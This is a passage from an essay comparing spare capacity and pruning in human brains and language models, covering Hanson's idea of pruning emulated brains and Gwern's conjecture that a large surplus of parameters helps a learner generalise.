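Removing capacity is much safer when there is a copy of the original. An engineer who removes too much from a language model can go back to the original, whereas a cave fish whose population has lost its eyes cannot get them back when it leaves the cave. Hanson considers similar cuts to an "em", a hypothetical copy of a human brain running on a computer. He thinks human brains have a lot of extra capacity, and guesses that for many jobs people could remove 50–90% of an em before its performance suffered too much. Researchers have made cuts of that size to some language models for particular tasks, but nobody has comparable evidence for brains.

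Engineers also have something like the central planner that brains lack, because they can measure how much every part of a model contributes to a task before removing anything. They may therefore be wrong to copy the early, rapid pruning that worked best in Navlakha and colleagues' simulations. Jin and colleagues got close to their best results by waiting until a quarter of training was over before pruning.

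Two reasons for spare capacity in brains also apply well to artificial networks. The first is uncertainty about which abilities will be needed. A developer can plan for a model that will only ever correct spreadsheet formulas, but can't predict everything people will ask a public chatbot, much as natural selection can't fit a brain in advance to the life a particular child will lead. The second is that learning a skill may take more capacity than using it. Children have the most synapses early in life, and artificial networks often learn better if developers prune them during or after training than if they start small. The similarity is suggestive, although the two kinds of pruning work very differently.

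### Does extra capacity help brains generalise?

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes another reason for the brain's size. He thinks the brain has far more parameters than it needs to store what it learns, and that the surplus helps it find general rules. Language models have relatively few parameters for the amount of text they see, and he argues that they therefore learn a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts, which works well on familiar problems but fails on unusual ones.

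Gwern's model for this is "grokking", which researchers have seen in small networks trained on simple arithmetic. The network first memorises the training examples and gets new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes finds a method that also works on new examples. He suggests that a very large network has more routes from memorising examples to finding a general method, and that training in large steps would keep knocking it out of solutions that depend on precise, memorised details. Such a learner would develop slowly and forget most of what it experienced, as children do.

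He suggests testing the idea on arithmetic first. Researchers would train small language models with the ordinary method and with his, and compare them on the hardest 0.1% of problems. His models might start out worse, but their errors should fall faster as training increased. For a full test, he imagines a model with perhaps 100 trillion parameters that learns from about 100 million words, or a million parameters for every word. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens for every parameter.

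Gwern rates his own conjecture "unlikely", which seems fair. The best evidence for it is the work on double descent, which shows that larger networks can generalise better even when data are scarce. Kim and colleagues found this with language models, provided they used a strong penalty on large weights. But their largest single model had about seven parameters per token, so the conjecture depends on the pattern continuing to a ratio roughly 100,000 times higher.

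It also treats each synapse as at least one parameter. If the brain uses many synapses to store the same thing reliably, it has fewer independent parameters than the count suggests. Gwern notes that ravens and parrots can seem almost as intelligent as chimpanzees, despite having much smaller brains. Birds pack their neurons tightly, so they may have more spare capacity than the size of their brains suggests, but they still pose a problem for the view that intelligence requires an enormous surplus.

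Most of the facts that the conjecture explains were already known when he proposed it, and they have other possible explanations. Short genetic instructions could account for the early surplus of synapses, and unpredictable lives could account for much of the brain's breadth. Childhood forgetting is more interesting because people lose most of their memories from the years when they have the most synapses, which makes a shortage of storage an unlikely cause. Gwern's explanation is that the young brain keeps changing its connections in search of better general rules, and so can't preserve the details.

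If Gwern is right, the surplus is useful mainly during learning, and an engineer could remove much of it afterwards. That would support training larger models, but not training them on everything. He wants to use a small, varied collection of text with the repetition removed, because he thinks having too many facts to memorise would hinder learning.
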